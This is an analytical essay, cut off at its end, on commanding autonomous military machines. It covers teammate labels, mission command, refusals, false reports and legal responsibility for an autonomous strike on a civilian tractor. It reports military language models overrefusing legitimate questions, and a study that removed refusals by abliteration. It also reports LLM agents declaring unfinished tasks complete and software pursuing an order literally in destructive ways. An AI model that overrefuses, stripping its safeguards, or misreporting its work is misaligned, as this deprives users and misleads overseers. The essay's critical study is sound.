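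If the second soldier ran because he was attached to the robot, his attachment defeated the robot's purpose, which was to take risks in place of a person. But his motive is unclear from the story. He may have needed the robot for the next bomb, or wanted to keep it from the enemy. Such anecdotes show that some soldiers become attached to robots, but not how common this is or how often it leads them to take risks.

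People can become attached to a machine even if nobody calls it a teammate. Groom cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in which half developed a social relationship with it, and some named it and spoke to it. Bomb-disposal robots were also designed for a task, not for friendship. Groom explains that people respond socially to machines that move around, react in real time or use language, even when nobody intended these as social signals. A spoken interface adds language to the signals a drone already gives.

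Wood suggests pairing a soldier with a particular program and loading it into different vehicles. The soldier would keep the familiar software if a vehicle were lost, and so could treat the vehicle as expendable. Nobody has shown that this works, and a soldier might become attached to the vehicle anyway. A standing order that nobody leaves cover to retrieve a robot, unless a commander decides it is worth the risk, would address the danger more directly.

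### Sidekicks, and experiments with labels

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) call that debate "quite sterile" for people who build systems. They propose a "sidekick", modelled on characters like Batman's butler Alfred, who does some of the hero's work and makes the rest easier without getting in the way. Their six design principles include automating chores, fitting in with the user's way of working, making limits clear and preferring simplicity to cleverness. They applied these to software for Army intelligence analysts, Navy aircraft maintainers and missile-defence analysts.

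None of the three programs directs a vehicle, and Bruni and colleagues had not yet compared their sidekick metaphor with others. "Sidekick" is also a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of them worked. Most of the principles would improve an ordinary tool just as much. The idea that software should anticipate its user's needs is more distinctive, but it brings back the problem of unrequested help. Two years earlier, Shneiderman had listed "sidekick" among the appealing images that designers might fail to live up to.

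The title of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, makes the question a matter of degree. This is more practical than an either-or choice for a complex machine, which could behave like a tool when it flies to a waypoint and more like a teammate when it proposes a new route.

*What's in a Name?* (Human Factors, June 2026) examined the effects of the labels themselves. Its three studies measured how much people credited an AI with agency, such as planning and setting goals, and with conscious experience, such as feelings.

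The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it, but a survey cannot show which came first. In the second study, 485 students read about a newcomer joining their team, either a person or an AI, described as a "teammate" or as "support". Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label made no difference to how students saw a human newcomer.

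The third study, of 505 students, used a starker contrast between "tool" and "teammate". Students attributed more agency and more conscious experience to the teammate. Those who perceived more agency also found the AI more useful, easier to interact with and more appealing to work with. But once the analysis accounted for perceived agency and experience, the word "teammate" lowered all three ratings. For ease of interaction, the label's direct effect was −0.42, while its indirect effect through agency was +0.09. These opposing effects largely offset each other, and for two of the three ratings the label had no significant overall correlation with the result. The study suggests that "teammate" may have made students feel threatened or worried about their jobs, but it did not test this.

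The study recommends "support" as a possible compromise, though neither experiment compared "support" with "tool". The students also only read descriptions of an imaginary AI at work and never used one. Their answers are weak evidence about soldiers, who will soon learn from experience what a machine can do.

Armed forces should still be concerned that the word "teammate" indirectly raised students' trust in the AI, including their sense that it cared about them, although the label did not make the AI more reliable. An army that wants trust to match reliability does not benefit from this increase.

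How independently a machine acts also affects whether people see it as a teammate, but only up to a point. In *Is it me or is it us*, people felt more like a team with a partly autonomous program than with one that had no autonomy, but high autonomy did not strengthen that feeling further. A more autonomous wingman will therefore not necessarily seem more like a teammate.

### Which design choices depend on the comparison

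A soldier needs to see what an autonomous aircraft is doing, know when it will interrupt her, set limits on it and call it back, whether it is described in the manual as a tool or a teammate.

The comparison matters most when designers decide whether the software should keep track of the person. A tool can work without tracking its operator, but a machine meant to help unasked needs information about her tasks, how busy she is and what she has already seen. An autonomous wingman with this information could hold back routine messages while its pilot evades a missile. But if its estimate of her situation is wrong, it could also hold back a fuel warning the pilot needs. Designers should therefore let such software delay only messages that can safely wait.

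The choice of comparison also affects staffing. An army that follows the handler model will keep the same soldier with the same software from development onwards, even though this complicates postings and takes training time. One that regards the machine as equipment will issue it from a pool. Keeping them together makes more sense for a few complex wingmen, and pooling makes more sense for cheap quadcopters that soldiers expect to lose.

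Names, faces and friendly voices rely most directly on the comparison with a teammate, and they are the hardest features to justify. Speech is useful to a pilot whose hands are busy, but it doesn't have to sound like a companion. A plain "fuel for ten minutes" gives the pilot the same information as a friendlier message, and probably makes him less likely to hesitate to sacrifice the autonomous aircraft.

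## Where the comparison with a subordinate fails

A subordinate has to carry out an order sensibly while the commander is somewhere else, but doesn't have to notice that the commander is tired. The first ability is much closer to what armed forces want from an autonomous aircraft over a bridge. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want machines to work under a commander's intent much as junior officers do. Mission command expects certain qualities of people, and the proposal depends on how many of them a machine can supply.

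### The seven principles

The U.S. Army's mission command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In 2020, Robert Bunker of the U.S. Army War College examined whether they apply to armed robots. According to a review by Viher (2020), Bunker thought that only competence and risk acceptance fully apply, because an algorithm can handle both without emotion. He ruled out mutual trust, which people build over time through shared experience. He thought the other four apply only in part, and work best for problems that can be well defined mathematically.

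It is doubtful that software can even accept risk. In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, enemy missiles keep helicopters away from a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends him to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle's software proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track and a slow, well-hidden path. The software estimates the risks, but the commander accepts them by choosing the track. The Army's manual also distinguishes a risk from a gamble, in which the commander acts without reasonable information about the outcome. A choice made by software can be a gamble without any outward sign, because the software's estimates may look just as precise in conditions for which nobody has tested it.

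Mutual trust may matter less than Bunker's verdict suggests. In the manual, commanders rely on their subordinates, and subordinates act boldly because they expect support if they make an honest mistake. A machine doesn't need that reassurance, since its designers set how cautious it is. But trust among officers also depends on predicting one another. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how Moltke developed interchangeable officers who could anticipate each other's actions without communicating. McDowell and colleagues expect the most capable AI to resemble an "alien" intelligence more than an animal one, which would make it hard for people to understand. A commander who predicts a lieutenant by imagining himself in the same position can't rely on that method with software.

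Armies check shared understanding with a confirmation briefing. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes subordinates restating the mission and the commander's intent and explaining their plan. A language model's plan may not match its explanation, so a better test for software is to ask the model how the aircraft would respond to something that isn't in the order, such as boats gathering upstream, and then run that case in a simulator to see whether the aircraft responds that way.

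In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, calls the seven principles "a wise approach for employing lethal autonomous weapons". His reasons concern the commander, whom the principles keep as the final decision-maker. He and Bunker can both be right, though they seem to disagree, because the principles can help a commander decide how much to delegate to a machine that could not itself practise mission command.

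### Initiative when the order no longer fits

Under American doctrine, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use their initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. They should contact the commander if they can. If there is no time and they are unsure whether to ask first, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

The manual's example is the Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. Under Corbett's rule, drones blown off course would return to preset key tasks, flying to the listed places and searching for the listed objects. A designer could instead program them to attack anything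 that looked like enemy property, as the paratroopers did, but few commanders would accept that. The paratroopers could use their own judgement about prisoners and civilians, so nobody had to write a rule for every encounter.

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a milder kind of initiative. Their commander tells the ambulance vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour will add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves the decision once the link returns.

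Relaxing a vehicle's limits when it loses its link is sensible with a wounded soldier aboard, but it would be dangerous as a general rule because an enemy could trigger it by jamming. Designers therefore need to decide which limits a vehicle may relax. A lost link could justify a longer journey, for example, but not a wider permission to fire. The story is fiction, so it illustrates the proposal without showing that any vehicle can do this.

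### What an order leaves out

According to the Army's manual, a mission order should leave out anything the force commonly understands. This keeps orders short, but the person who receives one has to supply the rest.

Miller uses American football to illustrate the problem. In a "Hail Mary", several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Shooting the defenders might help the play succeed, but no captain tells his players not to do it, and rule books generally don't mention guns. The players already know the rules of the game and of the society they play it in. Miller calls such shared goals, rules and expectations the "backplane".

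These unstated assumptions also help when the play breaks down. A quarterback who can't throw the pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows that the purpose of the play was to gain ground.

Miller points out that some machines already contain a little of this knowledge. Nuclear power plants have built-in fail-safes, and many drones return to a set point when they lose their signal. He wants designers to extend this, so that before carrying out an order that would probably destroy it, the aircraft checks with whoever gave it: "I can do that but I may not come back." Writing down every assumption would not solve the problem, because whoever gave the order would have to foresee every contingency, and would be programming the machine instead of delegating to it.

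### An order obeyed to the letter

Suppose the company at the river now has armed drones, and the commander orders the drones to let no enemy armour cross the bridge before seven. He wants this because his own brigade will cross at seven. He doesn't mention the brigade, since everyone in the company has heard about it.

The planning software finds two ways to carry out the order. Attacking vehicles as they arrive has an estimated 90 percent chance of stopping them all, and destroying the middle of the bridge has a 99 percent chance. Because the software was given only the goal, it selects the second option. No enemy armour crosses before seven, as ordered, but the brigade can't cross either.

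The commander could add a rule against damaging the bridge. The software might then scatter mines on the approach road, which would also stop the brigade. If he forbids mines, it might wait for the first enemy vehicles to reach the bridge and destroy them there, so that their wrecks block it. Each prohibition removes one bad plan. If he adds the purpose, "so that the brigade can cross at seven", it counts against all three plans, as long as the software can work out how each would affect the brigade.

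A lieutenant who had missed the briefing might not know about the brigade, but he would probably ask before destroying the only bridge. Designers can copy this part of his judgement fairly easily by making the machine request confirmation before it does anything it cannot undo. If the link is down, the software should fall back on the plan that leaves the bridge standing, even though that plan is less likely to stop the armour.

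### How much background language models supply

The planner behind "Airfield Denial" contained only what its designers had put in its task tree. A language model has learned from its training text that armies need bridges and that people disapprove of shooting footballers. But that text doesn't include the fact that this brigade crosses at seven, so somebody has to give the model that information or let it search the documents that contain it.

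*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether 16 models act on requirements that users leave unsaid, using 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones, one each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the earphones, the model needs to switch the sound to mono, so that both people hear everything, and correct a volume balance that favours one ear.

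The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. On average it met 72.7 percent of the requirements in each task, so many of its failures were partial. In the group of tasks that involved irreversible harm, such as deleting files that had no backup, the best result was 50 percent, from Claude Opus 4.5.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 partial failures in which the model could have found the information it needed. A common fault was acting without checking. This is more encouraging than if the model had lacked the knowledge, because designers can make software check certain things before it acts. In the bridge example, they could require it to look up who else plans to use a structure before it proposes destroying it.

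Models would fail at ordinary requests less often than the scores suggest, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every task that all the leading models passed. They also did not let the models ask questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. No people took the test, so a commander can't use it to judge whether software supplies less background than a new lieutenant does.

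A military version could give the same short orders, maps and briefing papers to software and to junior officers, and count how often each group defeats the purpose of an order. Some orders should have no hidden catch, to expose software that hesitates over every order. Both groups should be free to ask questions, with a penalty for the time each question takes.

### Success at hard tasks, failure at easy ones

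Commanders routinely infer one ability from another, assuming, for example, that an officer who can plan a river crossing can also read a timetable. This works because people tend to learn easy things before hard ones, and find roughly the same things easy.

Unlike a human subordinate, software may handle a difficult task well and fail at one that people find easy. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI had mastered nearly everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do "without thinking". This unevenness can also appear within a single task. In the irrigation test by Iannoli and colleagues, models usually guided the drones to every reading but then often misapplied a simple threshold.

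A newer version does not always have better judgement either. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9 percent of tasks, GPT-5.1 in 20.5 percent and GPT-5.2 in 33.7 percent. Soldiers seldom show such a drop in judgement after a promotion. Bunker's "yes" for competence therefore needs a qualification. A machine can be competent at the tasks in its test, but the test should include tasks that seem too easy to check.

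### Copies that fail together

Suppose five sentries watch a road, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a camouflaged tank. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. Now suppose five drones watch the road instead, all running the same recognition software, which also misses the tank 10 percent of the time. If all five have much the same view of the tank, they will all miss it about one time in ten, so five drones give the commander hardly any more protection than one.

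Copies of the same software are more interchangeable than any officers Moltke trained, which makes them predictable to one another and to an enemy. An enemy who captures one drone and finds a pattern that fools it can paint that pattern on every tank. Identical programs in similar positions will also tend to act alike, so they are likely to lack an advantage the paratroopers had in Sicily, where scattered groups confused the defenders partly by doing different things.

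Armies of people can share a mistake too. Neads and colleagues recall that French officers before 1940 dismissed armoured manoeuvre because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, although French tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. But officers who attended the same school don't all make the same error in the same second, as machines running the same software can. A force can reduce this risk by mixing software from different suppliers and updating only some of its drones at a time. Staggering updates also leaves it with a working version if an update is faulty. Both measures make the machines harder to maintain, and different suppliers may still have trained their software on the same pictures.

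### Refusing an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. In Miller's account of delegation, a subordinate may helpfully notice that an order is mistaken but has no responsibility to do so. That standard is reasonable for software that plans routes but too weak for a subordinate who can use force.

Some developers of military language models want fewer refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public and 3 military models refuse or deflect questions. They object that safety training makes models reject many legitimate military questions, particularly about violence, terrorism or military technology. They altered one military model with abliteration, which suppresses a model's tendency to refuse. The share of questions it answered rose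 by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. They want developers to aim for zero refusals.

A goal of zero refusals for models that answer questions should not be extended to machines that carry out attacks. The complaint about refused questions is fair, since a medic who asks about blast injuries needs an answer, and a model that refuses because of the word "blast" isn't exercising legal judgement. Attacks are different because a commander who wants a massacre has always needed many people to take part, and any of them might refuse, delay or report it. With machines that never refuse, one person's order could be enough.

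A machine that disobeys whenever its reading of the law differs from the commander's would be dangerous too, since it might mistakenly refuse a lawful order in the middle of a fight. As a more limited safeguard, the software could hold fire, give the reason (such as a marked hospital 50 metres from the target), and pass the order to a second person. Holding fire can also get people killed, so this would suit planned strikes better than decisions a missile crew has only seconds to make.

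### Career, fear, honour and false reports

Bunker writes, in a passage quoted by AUSA, which published his paper, that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". They don't need courage to stay at a bridge under fire, or a medal afterwards. But an army also cannot make them more careful by threatening a court martial or offering promotion. It has to change the software, the order or the conditions of use.

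People may still see motives in a machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant, as if it had grown fond of him. It does this because a quirk of its training makes it favour familiar data when it selects a beacon to follow. Soldiers who believed it was loyal would expect it to stay with the sergeant even if he handed his beacon to someone else, but it would presumably follow the beacon.

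People often hide failures to protect themselves, so a machine without ambition or fear might seem certain to report honestly. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines "never try to intentionally mislead a human supervisor" about whether they are following instructions, though he added "to date at least". This fairly described the planning software he worked with. Software of that kind displays "task complete" when a fixed condition is true, so a false report points to a broken sensor or a programming error.

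An agent built on a language model can declare its own work finished. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's 2026 test, a run ended when the agent announced that the task was complete or when it reached a limit, normally 50 steps, so agents could announce success on tasks whose requirements they had not met. This shows that agents can make mistaken reports, but the test was not designed to look for an intention to deceive. A soldier who reads a false "task complete" is misled whether or not the agent intended it. Developers could also unintentionally train a model to give misleading reports if they reward reports that look successful without checking the work.

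Designers can therefore no longer safely assume that Miller's remark holds. Part of the remedy is ordinary supervision, which the Army's manual already requires of commanders who delegate. They can use flight logs, time-stamped video and a second sensor to check whether an aircraft watched the bridge. The model that wrote the report should not be able to edit those records, and someone or something else should also check them.

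### Two replies

Supporters of delegation can answer that a machine doesn't need honour or common sense to do a limited job. In his Modern War Institute article, Corbett favours "specific, close-ended tasks", partly because they keep people involved in decisions to use force. On this view, a commander needs only to set limited tasks and receive accurate reports.

That is right for much of what armed forces want today. An aircraft can usefully search six places for a radar without knowing why the radar matters. But a list of tasks gives no guidance in a situation that nobody foresaw. Corbett's drone has the commander's intent only to the extent that the list captures it, so its operators still have to notice when the list is wrong. They also cannot assume that its reports are honest.

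People also misread intent. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered his cavalry to stop the enemy from carrying away "the guns". He could see from high ground which guns he meant, but his officers in the valley could not, and the Light Brigade charged the wrong ones. Armies hold confirmation briefings because such mistakes are always possible. Demanding that a machine never misunderstand an order would be unfair, because no officer could meet that standard.

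This is a good reason to compare error rates rather than assume they are equal. The kinds of error matter too. A lieutenant's misunderstanding usually affects one unit, and other officers may recognise it because they can imagine making it themselves. A software error may repeat in every copy and be so strange that nobody thought to check for it.

### When the machine gives the orders

Sparrow and Henschke question whether the machine will be the subordinate. The defence writer Paul Scharre popularised the "centaur" as an image of human-machine teams, with a human head directing a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to be minotaurs instead, with a machine's head directing human bodies. They argue that software is already good at ranking targets and choosing routes, while robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun.

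Software already directs people in some civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, it assigns workers items to fetch and shows them where each one is. The workers could not find the goods without it, because the software has goods stored wherever collection will be quickest. A gun crew that loads shells and fires at targets the software chooses would be in a similar position.

Software could come to command soldiers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat, based on drone images she cannot see. If the marks have usually been right, ignoring one may endanger her squad. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice to gain the force of orders, first psychologically and perhaps later under military rules. Faster fighting would add to the pressure to comply by leaving people less time to disagree.

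There is some evidence that people would resist being directed by machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people, though the cadets were not under fire. Bunker also considered machines in charge of people and, according to Viher, concluded that AI lacked the ability to lead in the human sense. Sparrow and Henschke's software could direct people without that ability, as a warehouse system does.

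One moral objection is that a machine commander would treat soldiers merely as means to an end. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that it would be wrong to give a machine that authority, because it seems to rank machines above people. But they add that anyone who shares this feeling will find it hard to explain why a machine may kill people but not give them orders. They also point out that who is in charge depends on which unit one considers, since a squad led by software could still belong to a company led by a human captain.

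When software instructs a soldier instead of the other way round, the problem of unstated assumptions also reverses. A soldier told to hold a bridge until seven can ask what happens at seven, and can guess that she should not blow it up. But she cannot easily tell whether the order omits the brigade because everyone knows about it or because nobody entered it into the software.

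## Who answers for an order given to a machine

A court can try soldiers who commit a war crime, and sometimes the officer who let it happen. Software that picks the wrong target cannot be guilty, so any blame has to fall on the people who built it, approved it or sent it.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out the rule for military commanders. Prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime such as a war crime, and that this resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. They must also show that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crime, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" in his power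 to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

A commander can be held responsible for a crime he neither ordered nor wanted, but the law takes account of what he could actually do. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, over murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander in another country to investigate.

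Article 28 partly fits the case of an armed autonomous aircraft. Its commander may control it effectively while the link works, may know from test results that it confuses tractors with tanks, and can keep it on the ground. But the aircraft cannot commit a war crime, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and the court can try only human beings. If no subordinate has committed a crime, the superior is not liable under Article 28. The commander also cannot punish the aircraft. Taking it out of service may prevent another mistake, but doesn't hold anyone to account for the first.

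The article still covers the people involved in using the machine. If an operator deliberately draws the strike area around a crowded market, and the commander sees the plan and does nothing, the subordinate is the operator, not the aircraft, which is only a weapon.

### The commander as the user of a weapon

A commander who sends the aircraft himself can answer for it directly, as a gunner answers for his shells. The laws of war require him to aim only at military targets and to take feasible precautions to verify that they are military. These laws also forbid an attack if the civilian harm he expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

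Treating the machine as a weapon makes it easier to say who attacked, but can make a conviction harder. Article 28 covers a commander who should have known what his troops were about to do, but a direct charge before the same court generally requires intent and knowledge. For a disproportionate attack, for example, prosecutors must show that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander can therefore be guilty of a war crime if he carelessly fails to notice that his soldiers are about to murder a family, but may not be if he carelessly releases a machine that kills the family. National military courts can often punish carelessness as neglect of duty, though that is usually a lesser offence. These courts also matter more for the main military powers, since the United States, Russia and China have not joined the international court.

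### A tractor inside the limits

Suppose the company commander at the river orders an armed aircraft to strike tracked armoured vehicles on the far bank between 02:00 and 04:00. He marks out an area measuring two kilometres by one, which lies a kilometre from the village. A reconnaissance flight at 01:30 finds no civilians in it. At 02:20 the enemy jams the link, and the aircraft carries on, as its lost-link rule allows. At 03:10 a family fleeing the village enters the area on a tracked tractor. The software identifies the tractor as an armoured vehicle, and the aircraft destroys it. In the manufacturer's tests, the software had made the same mistake with 6 of 100 tracked farm machines.

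| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The village was close, and the enemy might jam the link | The area, the hours and the lost-link rule |
| Operator | What the pictures showed until 02:20 | Could recall the aircraft until 02:20, but not afterwards |
| Developer | The error rate with farm machines | The software and the warnings in its manual |
| Approving authority | The test results, and roughly how many units would fly near farms | Where units may use the aircraft, and whether it may strike without a link |

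On these facts it is hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. The commander checked for civilians and set limits, and the operator could do nothing once the link was lost. The most important decision was to let the aircraft keep striking without a link. By 03:10 the commander's information about civilians was 100 minutes old, whereas a gunner's information usually ages about a minute between firing and impact. Whether that decision was reasonable depends largely on whether anyone had told the commander about tractors.

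Blame depends on what each person knew and did. If the manual gave the error rate and the commander knew that villagers were escaping on farm machines, he could hardly claim to be surprised. If the operator saw the family loading the tractor at 02:15 and said nothing, she missed the last chance to recall the aircraft. A developer who left the error rate out of the test report might face a lawsuit or a fraud charge, but a war crimes prosecutor would struggle to show that the developer intended or knew of this attack. If the approving authority read the error rate and cleared the aircraft for use over farmland without a warning, it took a risk on behalf of every commander who later used the aircraft.

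That risk adds up over many missions. Suppose a tracked tractor enters such an area on 5 percent of nights. The chance of a mistaken strike is then 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3 percent per mission. A commander planning one mission might accept that to stop a column of tanks. An authority that anticipates 1,000 such missions should expect about three mistaken strikes, and has only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The officials who approve a weapon may therefore have the best reason to foresee that it will kill civilians, though they cannot know whom or when.

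### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody is justly responsible for the deaths in it, and considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong target, in which case whoever uses it accepts the risk. The programmers also cannot predict the machine's choices if it really chooses for itself. The commander sent the machine into battle, but the more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices. The machine itself cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

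Marcus Schulzke replied in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility among many people. A private acts within limits set by officers, who follow rules that headquarters and ministers have approved, and each person answers for their own decisions. The same commanders and officials limit what an autonomous weapon may do, so Schulzke would divide responsibility for its actions among them and its makers.

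His account fits the tractor better than Sparrow's does. Sparrow's argument applies only if nobody could reasonably foresee the machine's conduct, but anyone who reads the test report can foresee a 6 percent error rate. Dividing responsibility also has a weakness, because the individual shares can add up to less than full responsibility for the deaths. All four people might have made defensible choices, and a reprimand for not reading a report is an inadequate response to the death of a family.

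One response is to make the state pay even if no individual is guilty. In *War Torts* (2016), the lawyer Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons. The relatives could then claim against the state without having to prove what the commander was thinking. State liability would not satisfy Sparrow's premise that a person must be responsible.

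### Control defined by a commander's duties

Much of the debate since 2013 has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined that year. Governments can agree on the phrase because it is vague. One government may take it to mean that a person controls every shot, and another that the weapon carries out its commander's intent.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Major Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes a definition of meaningful control based on duties that commanders already have. Under his definition, a commander has meaningful control if she understands what the weapon can and cannot do, can explain this to her forces, can limit at least where and when it operates, and can find out why it did something unexpected.

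How much more control the commander needs depends on the test results. Major Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than a person would. On roads far from any town, limits on place and time may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts that the weapon must not fire on. In a town where the software cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, a person has to supervise it. If the enemy may jam the link, the commander needs to instruct the weapon beforehand whether to keep attacking or stop when the link is lost. If the weapon can't accept such an instruction, she must plan as if nobody will be supervising it.

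By this standard, the commander at the river had the minimum control over place and time. He is open to criticism for letting the aircraft continue without a link so close to a village.

Major Miller accepts that sometimes nobody will be liable, just as a well-tested guided bomb can go astray and kill civilians without anyone having broken the law. But he argues that a failure is unforeseeable only the first time. After that, the commander has to report it and the army has to investigate, and anyone who keeps using the weapon in the same way can no longer claim they couldn't have foreseen another failure.

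This works if everyone can recognise the second failure as a repeat of the first. A tractor mistaken for a tank on a clear night and a bulldozer mistaken for one in fog may have different causes. Copies of the same software could make their first mistake in twenty places on one night, before any investigation has begun. Investigators also need to be able to reconstruct why the software chose its target. Major Miller concedes that if they can't, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

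His proposal is therefore more useful for designing and using weapons than for prosecuting commanders. He writes that a commander who fails to take the necessary measures may be criminally liable, but Article 28 still requires that a subordinate commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge the commander as the weapon's user, or under national law.

### Advance control directives

People who cannot supervise a machine while it acts can at least make the difficult decisions beforehand. Kate Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its main title with the paper by Hepworth and colleagues, proposes an advance control directive modelled on the advance care directive in medicine. In an advance care directive, a patient states which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide for herself. An advance control directive would record which actions a commander authorises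 a machine to take when nobody can usefully follow what it is doing.

Devitt identifies three such situations. A swarm may do too many things at once, a cyber defence may act too fast, and an underwater vehicle on a long patrol may do so little that its supervisor stops paying attention. She suggests changing the speed in simulation so that people can judge the machine's behaviour. The cyber defence would run slowly enough for them to work through each decision, and weeks of patrol would shrink to a length they could watch. Before signing, they would also need experience of the machine from its development, from exercises and from real operations.

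In the case of the aircraft at the river, the commander and his legal adviser could have simulated the night many times, varying when the refugees arrived and on what vehicles. They might have noticed that every bad outcome came after the link failed. The signed directive would also show investigators what the commander had considered, making it harder for him to say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

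The medical comparison fails in two ways. A patient decides about her own body, but the family on the tractor had no say in the directive that governed the aircraft. A doctor or relative can also interpret a patient's wishes in situations she did not foresee, but nobody can interpret the directive for an aircraft whose communications are jammed. Devitt offers a method for drawing up directives but does not specify what they must permit or forbid, so an army could follow the method carefully and still authorise too much.

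### A defence of weapons without live supervision

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Ethics and Information Technology, 2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that a person can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. In his view, people control tools but can never fully control outcomes. He compares such a weapon to a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building controls it, although he cannot steer the fragments and a civilian might be inside.

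People control an autonomous weapon through what they decide before launch. They choose its range, its explosive load, and where and when it operates. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that it must not strike. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine applies them. Only the policy loop needs a person. Wood adds that requiring human control over each attack would in effect ban many existing missile defences.

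Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users have decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead their users to stop deciding. Human approval does not guarantee human control. An analyst who approves whatever targets the software recommends, out of the same automation bias that affected Patriot crews, may have less control than a commander who sets careful limits and then loses contact with the system.

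Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take the more demanding view that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The family's presence on the tractor was such a reason, and the aircraft could not respond to it. Wood objects that no law requires weapons to respond to reasons, and that we control plenty of things that cannot. If he forgets that a sick colleague is coming to his office and the thermostat makes the room too cold, he has neglected a duty, but he was still in control of the thermostat.

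Wood is right about the law, and the example shows why losing sight of a machine need not excuse its user. It shows less about whether the use was acceptable. One of his own examples is almost the same as the tractor case. A soldier sends a weapon at night to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square, knowing that it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Wood says the soldier keeps meaningful control even if it does. On that view, having control is no evidence that civilians are safe. A grenade also goes off within seconds, while the aircraft at the river acted on a judgement that had been going out of date all night. Wood accepts that longer delays call for more precautions, but gives no way to tell how long is too long. He also assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law, and rules out weapons that keep learning during a mission.

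### The American rule

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive allows such weapons if they meet its standard of appropriate human judgement and pass a review by senior officials. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

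*Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, states that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system "when necessary". This cannot mean at every moment, because the directive's definition includes weapons that nobody supervises after launch. The institute also says that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. These are the same four parties as in the tractor case, and the rule does not specify how to divide the blame among them.

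The earlier 2012 version was more specific about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It barred such a weapon from choosing new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. That rule did not cover the aircraft at the river, because its commander had let it choose targets from the start. A directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the family's relatives could not sue under it.

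### The decision in Geneva

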